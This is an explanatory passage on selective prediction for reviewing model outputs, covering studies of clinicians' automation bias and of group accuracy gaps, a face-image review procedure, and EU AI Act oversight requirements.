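In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to read short case reports of patients with trouble breathing and decide how to treat them. A model used each patient's chest X-ray and medical data to score pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes. Each cause has its own treatment, and a patient could have any combination of the three.

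Each clinician first treated three patients without the model. For the next six, about half of the clinicians saw all its predictions. For the rest, the program replaced predictions likely to do harm with a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the predictions chosen for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong:

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
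|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their starting level, but clinicians still missed needed treatments more often than at the start. Jabbour and colleagues think some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have made the conditions they covered come to mind more easily.

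The increase in missed treatments was larger among clinicians who had never used such a tool (13 percentage points) than among those who had (2 points), so practice might help. But the researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians. In both groups, everyone treated the patients without the model first, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the extra misses.

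The program also decided which predictions to withhold by checking them against the known diagnoses. A real uncertainty score would leave many wrong predictions on the screen and hide many right ones, so this study tests how people respond to nearly perfect flags.

The notice helped with wildlife photographs but was followed by more misses in medicine, so the two experiments seem to conflict. One difference is that each wildlife photograph needed a single answer, whereas the clinicians saw some predictions while others were missing. An expression program that shows probabilities for six labels and hides the other two would resemble the medical case. It would be safer to hide all eight, tell the reviewer that the image needs a fresh judgment, and reveal the model's answer only after the reviewer has recorded one. Results may still differ for faces, so a developer should test the wording on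 the people who will do the reviewing.

Huber and colleagues suggest displaying the uncertainty of the comparison and the confidence in the decision beside every face match. Their curves show that the uncertainty is related to errors, but it would take an experiment like the two above to show whether reviewers make better decisions when they see these numbers.

### Withholding answers can widen gaps between groups

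A threshold that lowers the average error can help some groups less than others, or even make their results worse. Jones and colleagues tested this on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading pattern that a model could use. In the chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often had a chest tube to treat it. A model that relied on the tube would fail on patients with fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis.

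Average accuracy rose on all five collections as the models answered fewer inputs, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less. In a collection of sentence pairs, withholding half of the answers raised this group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-lowest group's from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate therefore rose from about one and a half times the next group's to five times. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task was to identify hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model withheld more answers. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to ordinary confidence.

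To explain this, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. At threshold $\tau$, the model answers correctly when the margin is at least $\tau$ and wrongly when it is at most $-\tau$. It withholds everything in between:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{P(m \geq \tau)}{P(m \geq \tau) + P(m \leq -\tau)}$$

Suppose that the margins of three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different centres. With a threshold of 1, the results would be:

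| Centre of the margins | Accuracy with no answers withheld | Accuracy with threshold 1 | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The gap between the top two groups grows from 24 to 28 percentage points. In the third group, the model is more often confidently wrong than confidently right. The threshold removes about 74% of the right answers in that group but only 62% of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls. Human reviewers don't correct the confident mistakes because they never see them.

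Choosing a different threshold for the whole collection won't remove such a gap. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group before the model withholds any answers. Withholding answers then improved accuracy in every group. The method needs group labels during training, which developers may not have or may not be allowed to collect for faces. Developers without these labels can still label the groups in a modest test set and check each group's coverage and error at the chosen threshold.

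### A review procedure

These results support using the uncertainty score as a second check, after tests for defects that have names:

1. Run separate detectors for covered faces, blur, bad exposure, drawings and images without a face. Where the remedy is obvious, apply it without waiting for a reviewer.
2. Calculate the uncertainty score for the remaining images, and flag as many of the highest as the reviewers have time for.
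3. Give reviewers the original photograph and the crop that the model received. Ask for their own answer before showing them the model's.
4. Have them record the cause from a fixed list that includes "several reasonable readings", "nothing wrong" and "can't tell".
5. Add a random sample of unflagged images to the review.
6. Compare the results by kind of damage and by group, then adjust the detectors, the threshold or the training data.

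The order of the first two steps can make a large difference. In the worked example, suppose the detectors find 200 of the 300 damaged images and wrongly mark 2% of the sound ones. If reviewers still look at 1,058 images in total, they would review the 394 that the detectors marked and the 664 with the highest uncertainty scores among the rest. If the AUROC for the remaining damage is still 0.70, they would see about 223 damaged images instead of 88. Reviewers would then use the score only for the cases it suits best, such as odd combinations of minor defects that no detector covers.

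Without the random sample, nobody could tell whether the program had missed 20 damaged images or 2,000. In the original example, 212 of the 8,942 unflagged images are damaged. A random sample of 500 would contain about 12 of them, which suggests about 215 in all, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 370. Since 88 damaged images were flagged, the estimated detection rate is 29%. If the sample contained no damaged images, there could still be up to about 50 among the unflagged ones.

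Reviewers should not know which images come from the random sample, because they may look at those images less carefully. This conflicts with the finding that a notice can improve accuracy. One solution is to show the same neutral instruction with every image, such as a reminder that some images are hard to read, and to hide the flag until the reviewer has answered.

The recorded causes show what to fix. If half of a month's flags come from one camera that takes blurred images, cleaning its lens will help more than a better model. If reviewers mark most of the flags for one group as "nothing wrong", the problem is probably the model or the quality measure. But flagged images don't show how common each cause is in the whole collection, because the score may miss some kinds of damage almost entirely. The random sample also corrects for this.

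### What EU law requires

European Union law will require human oversight of some face-reading systems. The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes emotion recognition and remote biometric identification but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, software that monitors the mood of a concert crowd counts as emotion recognition, but a device that only counts how often a newsreader smiles does not.

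*Article 14* of the Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not require uncertainty scores or a review threshold.

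For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The requirement does not cover emotion recognition, although ambiguous expressions are the hardest for a single reviewer to settle.

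These duties will apply to the systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. A 2026 amendment set this date, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for enforcement. The Act's prohibitions, however, have applied since 2 February 2025. They largely ban emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as Biometric Update reported when the Act passed.
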